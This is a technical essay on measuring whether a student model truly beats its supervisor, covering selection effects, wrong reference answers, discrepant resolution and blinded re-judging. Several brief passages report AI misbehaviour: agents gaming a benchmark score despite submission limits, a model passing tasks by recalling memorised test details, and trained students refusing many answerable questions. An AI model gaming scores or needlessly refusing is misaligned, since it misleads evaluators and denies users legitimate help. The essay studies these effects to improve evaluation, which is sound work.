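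A ranking that is stable overall can still be unreliable for models with close scores. On ImageNet, Recht and colleagues found that the first-place model fell to third on the new test, while the fourth-place model, which had originally scored only 0.4 points lower, rose to first. A claim that a student beats its supervisor by a point or less needs more precision than an overall ranking provides.

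The evidence from image benchmarks may also not apply to modern language models. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems agrees that rankings have carried over remarkably well between image datasets, even though absolute scores have not. But language models train on much of the internet, and some may have seen more test-like material than others. Many language benchmarks also combine results from different tasks, and adding a few weak models to such a benchmark can change how the best ones rank.

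### How to choose a student without inflating its score

The simplest remedy is to choose the student on one set of questions and test it once on another. With 1,000 correctly labelled reviews, a researcher could use 500 to pick the best of 20 students and the other 500 to compare the winner with its supervisor. The winner's luck on the first 500 doesn't carry over, so the usual formulas for the lead apply again. Testing on half as many reviews does raise the standard error, from about 1.2 points to 1.7 in the running example. The final test also works only once, because if a disappointing result leads the researcher to try another method, those 500 reviews have become part of the selection.

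Nested validation makes better use of a small test. To choose among the student's checkpoints, for example, a researcher can:

1. Divide the 1,000 reviews into five parts of 200, keeping reviews of the same film together.
2. Set one part aside and find the checkpoint with the best score on the other 800 reviews.
3. Score that checkpoint on the 200 reviews set aside.
4. Repeat this for each of the other parts and combine the five results.

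Every review then counts towards the final score, but none helps to choose the checkpoint it tests. The five rounds may pick different checkpoints, so the result describes the selection procedure rather than one finished student. The five choices also rely on overlapping data, which complicates the error bars. The procedure corrects only for the choices it includes. If the researcher had already used all 1,000 reviews to decide which training method to try, the selection effect from that decision remains.

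Both remedies remove luck from the reported score, but they still use correct labels to choose the student. For a claim about learning from the supervisor alone, the researcher can instead choose the student that agrees most with the supervisor's labels on held-out examples. This is legitimate, but it rewards imitation, so a student that copied the supervisor's every mistake would get a perfect score. The results of Burns and colleagues imply that, on the language tasks, choosing a checkpoint this way gained only about 5 points of PGR over using the final one, while choosing with correct labels gained 15. For the smaller models of Zhu and colleagues, choosing settings by agreement was no better than choosing them at random.

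Another option is to choose the checkpoint using signs from the training run itself. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) reports that when a model starts to fit wrong labels, it begins to forget other training examples. The paper's method, Label Wave, uses this change to choose a stopping point without held-out labels. It might work less well when the supervisor makes consistent mistakes, because the student can learn those almost as easily as the correct answers.

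A researcher can also choose the settings and the stopping rule on other tasks that have correct labels, then apply them unchanged to the task of interest. This is close to what someone would have to do on a task no human can label. The main uncertainty is whether the best choices are similar across tasks.

The details of a stopping rule can matter even when the validation labels are correct. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared several rules on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. When they trained to the end and then picked a checkpoint, choosing by the same measure as the final test often worked at least as well as choosing by the training objective. When that measure also decided when to stop training, it sometimes did worse. Saving every checkpoint and choosing afterwards therefore seems safer where the extra computation is feasible. Apicella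 and colleagues compared each choice with the best test score in the whole run, which is inflated by luck, so the true losses were probably smaller than they appear.

Limiting submissions gives developers fewer chances to score well by luck. Singh and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena allow each company perhaps three private versions at a time and publish every score, without letting companies withdraw any. But Wen and colleagues found that only a very strict limit, about ten submissions in hundreds of hours, stopped Anthropic's agents from gaming the score. Under any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and found the same tricks. Wen and colleagues recommend searching for methods on several datasets and then testing the result on new ones. Testing on a different kind of data from the same task was not enough, because some methods that exploited patterns in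 the mathematics and coding data still passed.

Pre-registration means writing down the exact experiment before running it, including the method, the number of seeds, the rule for choosing a checkpoint and the test. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes it as a standard way to discourage researchers from adapting their analysis to results they have already seen. It doesn't suit exploratory research, where each experiment depends on the last, but a researcher can explore freely, then register one final comparison and run it on new data. *The reusable holdout* proposes a more flexible alternative, a test set designed to stay valid through repeated use. Such a set would not stop someone from using correct labels that the supervisor lacks to choose the student.

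When a new test is too expensive, researchers can make the comparison fairer by giving the supervisor as many attempts as the student. If they report the best of 20 students, they can also train 20 supervisors, or try 20 prompts on one supervisor, and report the best. The two selection effects cancel only if the scores are about equally noisy, so this is a rough correction. If the claim is about a training method, averaging over all the students avoids the problem. In either case, a paper should state how many seeds, checkpoints and methods the researchers scored, including those they abandoned, because readers can't estimate the selection effect otherwise.

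## How do wrong reference answers distort the comparison?

The calculations so far have mostly treated the reference answers as correct. But reference answers contain mistakes, and neither a longer test nor more training runs will remove them. If the mistakes are unrelated to either system, they only make the student's lead look smaller than it is. But if the supervisor tends to make the same mistakes that appear in the reference answers, a clearly better student can score lower than the supervisor.

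### Errors unrelated to either system

Suppose a share e of the reference answers to a set of yes/no questions is wrong, and the errors fall at random, regardless of what the student and supervisor answered. An answer then matches the reference when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = (1 − e) × true accuracy + e × (1 − true accuracy) = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

The e at the front is the same for both systems, so it disappears when the supervisor's score is subtracted from the student's:

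measured lead = (1 − 2e) × true lead

If 10% of the reference answers are wrong, a supervisor whose true accuracy is 80% scores 74%, and a student whose true accuracy is 90% scores 82%, so the student's lead shrinks from 10 points to 8. As long as fewer than half of the references are wrong, the better system still scores higher on average. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short proof and credits the result to Angluin and Laird, who proposed this model of label errors in 1988.

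PGR doesn't change, because the same factor multiplies the student's lead and the gap between supervisor and ceiling. The measured lead shrinks less on questions with more than two options, because when the reference answer is wrong, a system that makes a mistake will often choose a different wrong answer. With four options and evenly spread mistakes, the factor is 1 − 4e/3, and the 10-point lead is measured as 8.7 points.

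The main cost of independent errors is that the researcher needs a longer test. On yes/no questions, a wrong reference doesn't change how often student and supervisor disagree, only which of them gets the mark. The earlier formula for test size therefore still works with the smaller lead. For a true lead of 3 points, when exactly one system is right on 15% of questions, 80% power requires:

| References wrong | Measured lead | Questions needed |
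|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 points | 1,300 |
| 5% | 2.7 points | 1,600 |
| 10% | 2.4 points | 2,000 |
| 20% | 1.8 points | 3,600 |
| 30% | 1.2 points | 8,200 |

The number grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)². Diochnos derives the same growth rate for the number of noisy examples a learning algorithm needs to find a good classifier.

Cheap, noisy references can therefore be a good choice if their errors are independent. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, when using a fixed budget of noisy labels to identify the better of two classifiers, it is better to collect one label each for many questions than several labels each for fewer. Suppose a researcher can pay for 3,000 labels from annotators who are right 80% of the time. With one label on each of 3,000 questions, the 3-point lead shrinks to 1.8 points, or about 2.5 standard errors. With a majority vote of three annotators on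 each of 1,000 questions, the lead is 2.4 points, but this is only about 1.9 standard errors.

### When the supervisor shares the reference's mistakes

Annotators rarely make mistakes at random. They find the same questions confusing, and a supervisor may find them confusing too.

Take 1,000 yes/no questions. The supervisor is truly right on 800, the student is truly right on 900, and the reference is wrong on 100. The supervisor makes all 100 of the reference's mistakes, while the student makes only 20 of them. The marks then work out as follows:

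| | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it truly gets right | 800 | 900 |
| Marks lost because it is right and the reference is wrong | 0 | 80 |
| Marks gained because it makes the reference's mistake | 100 | 20 |
| Measured score | 900 (90%) | 840 (84%) |

The student is ten points better than the supervisor but scores six points worse. A significance test would not reveal the mistake, since McNemar's test gives p below 0.001 regardless of how the remaining errors overlap. Adding more questions of the same kind would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion.

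Let s be the share of the reference's mistakes that a system also makes. On yes/no questions:

measured accuracy = true accuracy + e × (2s − 1)

measured lead = true lead − 2e × (supervisor's s − student's s)

In the example, the last term is 2 × 10% × (1 − 0.2), or 16 points, which turns a 10-point lead into a 6-point deficit. The order reverses whenever this term is larger than the true lead. Less extreme conditions can erase a small lead. With 5% of references wrong, a true 3-point lead disappears if the supervisor makes 50% of the reference's mistakes and the student makes 20%.

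The references could easily share the supervisor's errors if they come from similar people. A company might hire crowd workers to label film reviews for training, then hire similar workers to label the test reviews. If both groups misread sarcastic praise, the student loses a mark each time it labels such a review correctly, and taking a majority vote among the workers wouldn't help much. If the supervisor itself writes the references, it scores 100%, so no student can beat it.

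A supervisor model can share the reference's mistakes when it learned from the same source of labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses 103 public image classifiers and ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which people have relabelled twice. By the newer relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The typical classifier gave the same wrong label as the original on 47% of the mislabelled photographs. With 1,000 possible labels, this much agreement can't be coincidence. Most of these classifiers learned from ImageNet's own training labels and probably picked up the annotators' habits, although some wrong labels also name something that looks very like the real object.

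A better model doesn't necessarily share fewer of these mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), an older study of image classifiers, found that larger models reproduced systematic labelling errors more than smaller ones did. On the mislabelled images, the larger models scored higher against the original labels and lower against the corrected ones.

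The same problem may lower PGR in weak-to-strong experiments. In the setup of Burns and colleagues, the supervisor and the strong ceiling both learn from the dataset's own labels, including any errors, while the student sees only the supervisor's labels. Suppose the true accuracies are 70% for the supervisor, 80% for the student and 85% for the ceiling, and 5% of the test references are wrong. If the supervisor and ceiling each repeat half of those errors, their scores don't change. If the student repeats only a fifth of them, its measured accuracy drops to 77%. PGR then falls from 0.67 to 0.47, even though the student's true accuracy is still 80%. The real effect is probably smaller, since the student learns some of the dataset's errors from its supervisor.

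### When the references resemble the student

References made with the help of a model similar to the student have the opposite effect. Suppose the student and supervisor are each right on 80% of questions, and 10% of the references are wrong. If the student gives the same wrong answer as the reference on 80% of those questions, and the supervisor does so on 20%, the student scores 86% and the supervisor 74%, a 12-point lead even though they are equally accurate.

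Model-made references are already common. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists older automatic judges among the sources of wrong labels in current benchmarks. It also found that new benchmarks often copy questions from old ones without checking the answers. A second benchmark used to confirm a student's lead may therefore contain the same errors as the first.

Corrected reference answers can also distort the comparison if they favour models similar to those that helped make the corrections. Guo looked at how 22 models that match images with text descriptions scored on ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that a strong classifier got wrong. On the original answers, the models scored 3.7 points lower than their ordinary ImageNet results would predict. On the corrected answers, they scored 2.1 points higher than predicted. But AI judges supplied many of the corrections,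 choosing partly among options that an image-text model had proposed. On the half of the benchmark where people supplied the corrections, the models went from 12.5 points below the prediction to 8.4 below. The two results cover different images, so they don't prove that the AI-assisted corrections favoured similar models, but they are a reason to be wary of the change from negative to positive.

A student can also match the references because it saw them in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes 31 programming tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone. For one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instructions didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software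 had added a parameter with that name. A student with this kind of memory could outscore a human programmer who writes equally good code.

### Why bad references pile up among a good model's failures

As a model improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, but the number of wrong references stays the same. The wrong references therefore account for a growing share of the questions it seems to fail. For a test of 1,000 yes/no questions with 50 wrong references, and errors unrelated to the model's:

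| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Questions marked wrong | Of these, wrong references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68% | 320 | 35 (11%) |
| 90% | 86% | 140 | 45 (32%) |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95 | about 48 (50%) |
| 99% | 94.1% | 59 | about 50 (84%) |

If 5% of a test's reference answers are wrong, a perfect model would score 95%, because its correct answers to those questions would be marked as failures. A model that scores above 95% must be reproducing some of the reference's mistakes.

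Small differences between good systems also become harder to trust. If the supervisor is right 95% of the time, even a perfect student can lead by only 5 points. But if 5% of the references are wrong, mistakes that either system shares with them can shift the measured lead by up to 10 points in either direction.

Guo found that wrong labels were concentrated among the photographs counted as classifier errors. Of the photographs counted as errors for one standard classifier, 28% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all photographs. All 66 classifiers in the main group got the same 1,892 photographs wrong, and 61% of those whose label the relabelling could settle were mislabelled. By these figures, about a fifth of the mislabelled photographs were counted as errors for all 66 classifiers, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

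The older relabelling gives higher rates, 15.7% overall and 69% for the photographs that all 66 classifiers missed. The two relabellings disagree on 14% of the photographs, so neither set of rates is exact, but both show the same pattern. Only 11% of the 1,892 photographs seem difficult in the intended sense, meaning that they had a correct label, showed a single labelled object and were misidentified by every classifier.

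Wrong labels can be common among the examples that models miss even when they are rare in the whole test set. Only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's test labels are wrong, but in the strictest selections, which kept only images that several very accurate classifiers all missed, about half the images were mislabelled. These selections contained between 13 and 36 images.

Researchers often build hard tests by keeping the questions that existing models fail, but this also keeps questions whose reference answers are wrong. On the half of ImageNet-Hard that came from ImageNet, Guo found that 32% of the images had no correct label among the accepted answers. When Guo rescored the best model against only the objects that people had found in each image, its accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. The change was small because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The model gained credit for 26% of its original failures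 and lost credit for 13% of its original successes, where it had matched a label for something that wasn't in the picture.

The same thing can happen when a researcher looks for abilities the supervisor lacks by testing a student only on questions the supervisor got wrong. In the table above, a supervisor with 90% true accuracy appears to fail 140 questions, but the references are wrong on 45 of them, so a perfect student would score only 68% on this set.

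### How many references are wrong

The rate of wrong reference answers varies widely between benchmarks and depends on how hard the auditors look and what they count as an error. In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues estimated an average of at least 3.3% across ten popular test sets. Their software flagged suspicious labels, and crowd workers then checked them. Recent audits of harder benchmarks have found much higher rates.

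**Programming.** In SWE-Bench Pro, a model adds features to real software, and hidden tests check its code. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running its tests and reading its code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. Neither group reviewed the unflagged tasks in the same depth, so the true number could be higher.

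Some of the hidden tests required details that weren't in the instructions, so correct code failed. Others checked too little, so incomplete code passed. The engineers judged insufficient checking to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI agents judged it to be the main problem in 4.1%. Either kind of broken test often gives the student and supervisor the same mark even when the student did better. On a yes/no question that the student gets right and the supervisor gets wrong, a wrong reference answer marks the student wrong and the supervisor right.

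The best frontier model score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If between 27.4% and 34.1% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score between 66% and 73%, so at least 8 to 14 points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

OpenAI had made that recommendation in February 2026, after finding problems in an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, because the audit did not cover the other 362.

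**Science.** Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions from many subjects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the error rate is about 10% to 25%. All 99 questions needed several steps of reasoning and an exact written answer, so the rate may be different elsewhere in the exam.

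Some questions had no single right answer. One asked how long a material lasts under repeated stress, which required assuming a maximum number of cycles. The reference answer assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that chose it would lose the mark even if its physics were correct.

The highest rates of wrong reference answers come from tests that ask a model to translate an English question into SQL, the language of most databases. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev, a widely used set of 498 questions, and in 62.8% of the 121 questions with public answers in a newer benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow. An AI agent looked for errors, and SQL experts made every final decision. One question was about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query also counted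 kindergarten.

An earlier audit found errors in 32.3% of BIRD Mini-Dev. *SALUS* (2026) estimates 37% for BIRD's full development set, from which Mini-Dev is drawn. Different definitions of an error probably explain part of the difference, since Jin and Zhu also count ambiguous questions as errors.

Audits that look only at failed questions miss the errors that inflate models' scores most. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic language model, describes an audit of benchmark questions that at least one of several strong models had failed, which removed 6.0% of a 15,675-question test in Arabic dialects. The paper points out that this method can't find a wrong reference answer that every model matches.

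### Do rankings survive?

Correcting the references often changes scores more than it changes the order of the models. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested twelve language models on 3,076 medical exam questions in September 2026 and also audited 612 of the reference answers. Claude Opus 5.5 answered each question itself and judged the reference, without seeing the tested models' answers. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the reference, checked every objection. In the end, 125 objections stood:

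| Questions audited | Number | References still in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve models wrong | 107 | 65 (61%) |
| The four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 (13%) |
| All twelve models right (random sample) | 60 | 0 |

Removing the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. Their ranking stayed the same, except that two models that had tied at 86.83% ended up 0.3 points apart.

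This is fairly good evidence that the overall ranking was sound, but it has limits. The 65 removed questions that every model failed could not have affected the order, because they lowered all twelve scores equally. Only the other 60 removed questions could have changed it, and most of the twelve models were too far apart for 60 questions to reorder them. The auditor was also a language model, and no clinician confirmed its decisions. On 45 of the questions that all twelve models failed, the auditor gave the same answer as most of them, which could mean either that the reference was wrong or that language models share a mistake. The audit found no errors in a sample of 60 of the 1,448 questions that every model got right, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5% among them.

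Model rankings on image benchmarks are similarly stable. On ImageNet-Hard, Guo found that the original and corrected rankings of 103 models had a Kendall's tau of 0.90 to 0.93, depending on the method (tau measures agreement between rankings, and 1 means they are identical). On the ImageNet half, no top-ten model moved by more than two places. In an audit of five image generators, *KnowVis* (2026) found that correcting an automatic judge's mistakes moved no model by more than one place.

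But correcting the reference answers can change the rankings. Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and tested 16 systems on both versions. Some systems moved by as many as nine places. One called CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to first. The ranking on the uncorrected sample correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample was reasonably representative, but at only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected sample. With 100 questions and 16 systems, some of this movement is noise. Still, a test with this many errors can't support a claim about a small lead. *SALUS* calculates that, with 37% of the references wrong, BIRD's development set can't reliably distinguish the first-placed system from any of the next 20.

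The systems on BIRD's leaderboard are also in a similar order on its hidden test set, with a Kendall's tau of 0.66 among the top 30. This is less reassuring than it could be, because the hidden references are not known to be free of errors. *SALUS* raises the possibility that both sets contain similar errors, so that a system that matches those errors would rank highly on both.

Stable rankings are weaker evidence when one of the two systems resembles the source of the references. The twelve medical models are all language models trained on much of the same text, while the exam questions came from people. Each model probably makes a similar share of the reference's mistakes, so the term 2e × (supervisor's s − student's s) is close to zero for any pair of them. But the term can be large for a student and its supervisor if the supervisor is a group of annotators similar to those who wrote the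 references, even on a benchmark where correcting the references never changed the order of any two language models.

A few wrong references can reverse the result in the earlier 500-review example. The student won 45 of the 75 disagreements and the supervisor won 30. References on the other 425 reviews don't affect the lead, because student and supervisor gave the same answer. If the references were in doubt on 13% of the disagreements, as in the medical audit, about ten of the 75 could be wrong. If six of these were among the student's wins and four among its losses, the true count would be 43 to 32, and the student would still be ahead. If nine were among its wins and one among its losses, as might happen with references from a model similar to the student, the supervisor would actually be ahead by 38 to 37.

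## How can disputed answers be judged again without bias?

When some reference answers are wrong, a better judge can review the disputed questions. Researchers often start with the questions the student apparently got wrong, since a wrong reference answer could have lowered its score there. But reviewing only those questions favours the student even if the judge makes no mistakes, because the student's score can rise but never fall.

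### Why reviewing only the student's errors inflates its score

Suppose the student and supervisor each answer 800 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly, the reference answers are wrong on 100, and all three make their mistakes independently. The student then differs from the reference on 260 questions, and the reference is wrong on 80 of those. A perfect judge who reviews the 260 will correct those 80 references, but won't see the other 20 wrong ones because the student gave the same wrong answers.

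| | Student | Supervisor | Student's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Original references | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| A perfect judge reviews the student's 260 apparent errors | 82% | 78.8% | 3.2 points |
| A coin toss settles each of the 260 | 87% | 71% | 16 points |

After the perfect judge's review, 20 reference answers are still wrong. The student gets a mark for each of them, so it scores above its true accuracy. The supervisor is right on 16 of those 20 questions and loses a mark on each. The coin toss raises the student's score even more, because it gives the student half of the 260 disputed marks regardless of whether its answers are right.

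When the student and supervisor disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them matches the reference. Reviewing only the student's apparent errors therefore rechecks every disagreement where the supervisor matched the reference and none where the student did.

Milder versions of this problem occur in current AI research. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, rechecked the answer key only on multiple-choice questions that at most one model got right. It found and corrected two wrong keys, both on a high-school exam with 25 such questions. The corrections look sound and hardly affect comparisons between the models, because nearly all of them missed those questions. But a comparison with students who took the exam would be unfair, because nobody looked for wrong keys that the models had matched.

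### Discrepant resolution in medical testing

Medical researchers ran into this problem when a new test could detect infections that the established test missed. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* describes the usual response, called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. Investigators used another method to retest specimens that were positive on the new test but negative on the old one. If the result was positive, they reclassified the person as infected and recalculated the new test's accuracy.

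The statistician Alula Hadgu criticised discrepant resolution in *The Lancet* in 1996, as did the epidemiologist William Miller in a 1998 paper subtitled "When Two Wrongs Do Not Make a Right". They objected that the new test's results determined which specimens were retested. The main defence was that the original comparison is also biased, because it counts every error of the old test against the new one, and that discrepant resolution may be less biased.

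The example above shows how both sides could be partly right. The perfect judge's review moved the student's score from six points too low to two points too high, which helps anyone who only wants to know the student's accuracy. But it also turned a correctly measured tie into a false lead of 3.2 points.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against retesting only the disputed cases and using the retests to revise the original results. In its example, a new test and an older, imperfect one agree for 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. Investigators retest the other nine with the best available method, which supports the new test eight times and the old test once. If they then change the old test's results to match the retests, the new test appears to agree with the corrected results for 219 people,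 or 99.5%.

But the new test was right for only 212 people, because both tests were wrong for seven of the 211 on whom they agreed. Six of those seven had the disease. The new test therefore found 44 of the 51 people who had it (86%), not the 45 of 46 (98%) that the revised table implies.

The guidance recommends reporting the original table, not the revised one. It also says that repeating either test doesn't help show which is right. By the same reasoning, researchers can't settle a dispute between student and supervisor by asking either of them again.

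Some medical studies still report revised figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement on positive results "improved to 95.3%" after investigators examined 62 discrepancies, 34 of which remained unresolved. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also describes retesting disputed specimens, but it reports those findings separately and leaves the performance figures unchanged.

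Discrepant resolution goes wrong when researchers use disagreements between tests to correct the reference answers. To show whether a new test is better than the one that defines the right answer, Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, recommend examining the cases where the two disagree and settling them with a "fair umpire". The umpire can be imperfect, as long as it can distinguish people with the disease from people without it and doesn't favour either test. It need not be a third test, and could be whether the patients respond to treatment.

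### Why only the disagreements matter

A researcher can ignore the old reference answers and have a better judge decide only the questions on which the student and supervisor disagree, because the questions on which they agree don't affect the student's lead over the supervisor.

Suppose the two systems answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and disagree on 150. The judge finds the student right on 90, the supervisor right on 50 and neither right on 10. The student's lead is (90 − 50)/1,000, or 4 points. The earlier formula for paired comparisons gives a standard error of √(140 − 40²/1,000)/1,000, or 1.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 6.3 points.

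Judging 150 questions drawn at random from the whole test would be much less informative. Only about 22 of them would be disagreements, and the standard error would be about 3.0 points.

A disagreement rate of 15% is realistic and perhaps low. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that leading models disagreed with one another on 16% to 38% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions from 14 subjects, even when their overall scores were close. A student that learned from its supervisor will probably disagree with it less often than two unrelated models disagree with each other.

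If there are too many disagreements to judge, a random sample is enough. The student's overall lead is estimated by taking its wins minus the supervisor's, dividing by the number of disagreements judged, and multiplying by the share of all questions on which the two disagree. Suppose the two disagree on 150 questions, or 15% of the total, and 75 of these are judged, with 45 for the student, 25 for the supervisor and 5 for neither. The estimated lead is 0.15 × (45 − 25)/75, again 4 points, but the 95% interval widens to about 0.8 to 7.2 points. The sample has to be random because picking the most interesting disputes would bring back the selection problem.

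The FDA guidance is more pessimistic, saying that resolving the disagreements can show which test is right more often but not how much more often. Yet in its own example, the new test was right in eight of the disputed cases and the old test in one. That difference of seven is exactly the difference in overall accuracy, since the new test was right for 212 people and the old one for 205.

However, the disagreements don't show the ratio of the two error rates. The old test would be wrong in eight disagreements and the new one in one whether they made 8 and 1 errors in total, or shared another 100 errors and made 108 and 101. The disagreements also don't show how many infected people each test misses, or how large the difference between the tests would be where the disease is rarer. Similarly, the student's 4-point lead applies only to this mixture of questions.

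The method does work for PGR, because the numerator and denominator are each a difference between two systems' scores. For the denominator, the judge also has to assess the answers to questions on which the supervisor and the strong ceiling disagree.

### What the judge's own mistakes do to the lead

Each time the judge awards a disagreement to the wrong side, one side loses a win and the other gains one, so the measured lead shifts by two questions:

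measured lead = true lead + 2 × (wrong verdicts for the student − wrong verdicts for the supervisor) / all questions

The estimate is unbiased if the two kinds of wrong verdict are equally common. This isn't quite the same as being equally reliable on both sides' answers. A judge who is wrong 20% of the time, whoever is right, will wrongly take away 18 of the student's 90 wins but only 10 of the supervisor's 50. The measured lead therefore shrinks, but it doesn't change direction unless the judge is wrong more than half the time:

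| Share of verdicts for the wrong side | Student's wins | Supervisor's wins | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 50 | 4.0 points |
| 10% | 86 | 54 | 3.2 points |
| 20% | 82 | 58 | 2.4 points |
| 30% | 78 | 62 | 1.6 points |

At 20%, the lead is still just significant (p = 0.04). At 30%, it isn't.

A judge who shares the supervisor's habits does far more damage. Suppose the judge wrongly sides with the supervisor on 30% of the questions that the student gets right, but with the student on only 5% of those that the supervisor gets right. The overall error rate is 21%, about the same as in the third row of the table. But the student now wins only about 65 disagreements and the supervisor about 75, so the student's true lead of 4 points appears as a deficit of about 1 point.

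The opposite bias can make the student appear to lead when the two are equally accurate. If student and supervisor are each right on 70 of the disagreements, and the judge has the same habits but in the student's favour, the measured lead is 3.5 points with a p-value of 0.003. The judge's independence from both sides therefore matters more than high accuracy.

A judge that trained the student isn't independent of it. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), AI judges supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning and often rejected correct answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?". Students based on Llama then refused to answer 83% of new questions of this kind that the original model had almost always got right. Students trained with equally frequent but random rejections refused 42%, and students trained with an answer key refused 3%. If the same judge compared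 such a student with its supervisor, it would often reject the supervisor's correct answers to the questions the student had learned to avoid.

A model closely related to the student is also a poor choice of judge, because AI judges tend to prefer their own output. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 newer models. Most had weakened or disappeared, but this tendency was one of only three findings that had grown stronger.

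A judge from another company may not be enough to avoid bias. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

### When every model disagrees with the reference

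Another way to find wrong reference answers is to look for questions on which many models agree with one another but not with the key. On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder posted a preprint describing a test of this method on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 of its questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

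On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer and the answer key had a different one. Yue and Vance could resolve 63 of these, and the key was wrong in every one. The models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose an option that differed from both the key's and the models'.

One of the 69 questions was how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The answer key listed both as falling. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it takes from net exports.

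An earlier expert review, described in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), had already found 34 of the 63 errors, so 29 were new. That review had found 85 wrong answer keys among the 5,406 questions, and the twelve models unanimously disagreed with only those 34. Checking only the keys that the models unanimously disagreed with would have missed the other 51, or 60% of the errors that review found.

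Unanimous opposition from the models is therefore a very good sign that an MMLU key is wrong, but it finds only some of the errors, and correcting those always favours the models. Correcting the 61 keys would raise every model's score by 1.1 points and leave the differences between the twelve unchanged. If one of the models were a student and its supervisor were a person who had given the keyed answers, the corrections would raise the student's score by 1.1 points and lower the supervisor's by the same amount. Those corrections would be justified, but wrong keys that the models had matched would remain.

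An older study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found much the same on a small scale. It lists only seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. However, the key was right on most of the 160 questions that all 37 models missed. When all the models miss a question without agreeing on an answer, the question is usually just hard.

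Unanimity is less reliable on harder questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined eight candidate answers to each medical question. When all eight agreed, their answer differed from the key in 13% to 22% of cases on three benchmarks, and in 79% on the much harder MedXpertQA. The key may be wrong in some of these disagreements, but surely not in most.

With fewer models, unanimity is also easier to reach by chance or shared error. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used three models, which all disagreed with the answer key on 134 of 1,500 questions about images. The paper sensibly treated these questions as candidates for human review, since two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time.

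### Running the review

The judges should see each question with the two answers in random order, without knowing which system gave which answer or which one matched the old reference. Language models often have a recognisable style, so it helps to show only the final answers or reword both in the same plain form. Researchers can check the blinding by asking the judges afterwards to guess which answers were the student's. If they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding didn't work.

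People who labelled the training data shouldn't judge, and neither should people recruited and instructed in the same way. The rules for what counts as correct should be in writing before anyone sees the disagreements.

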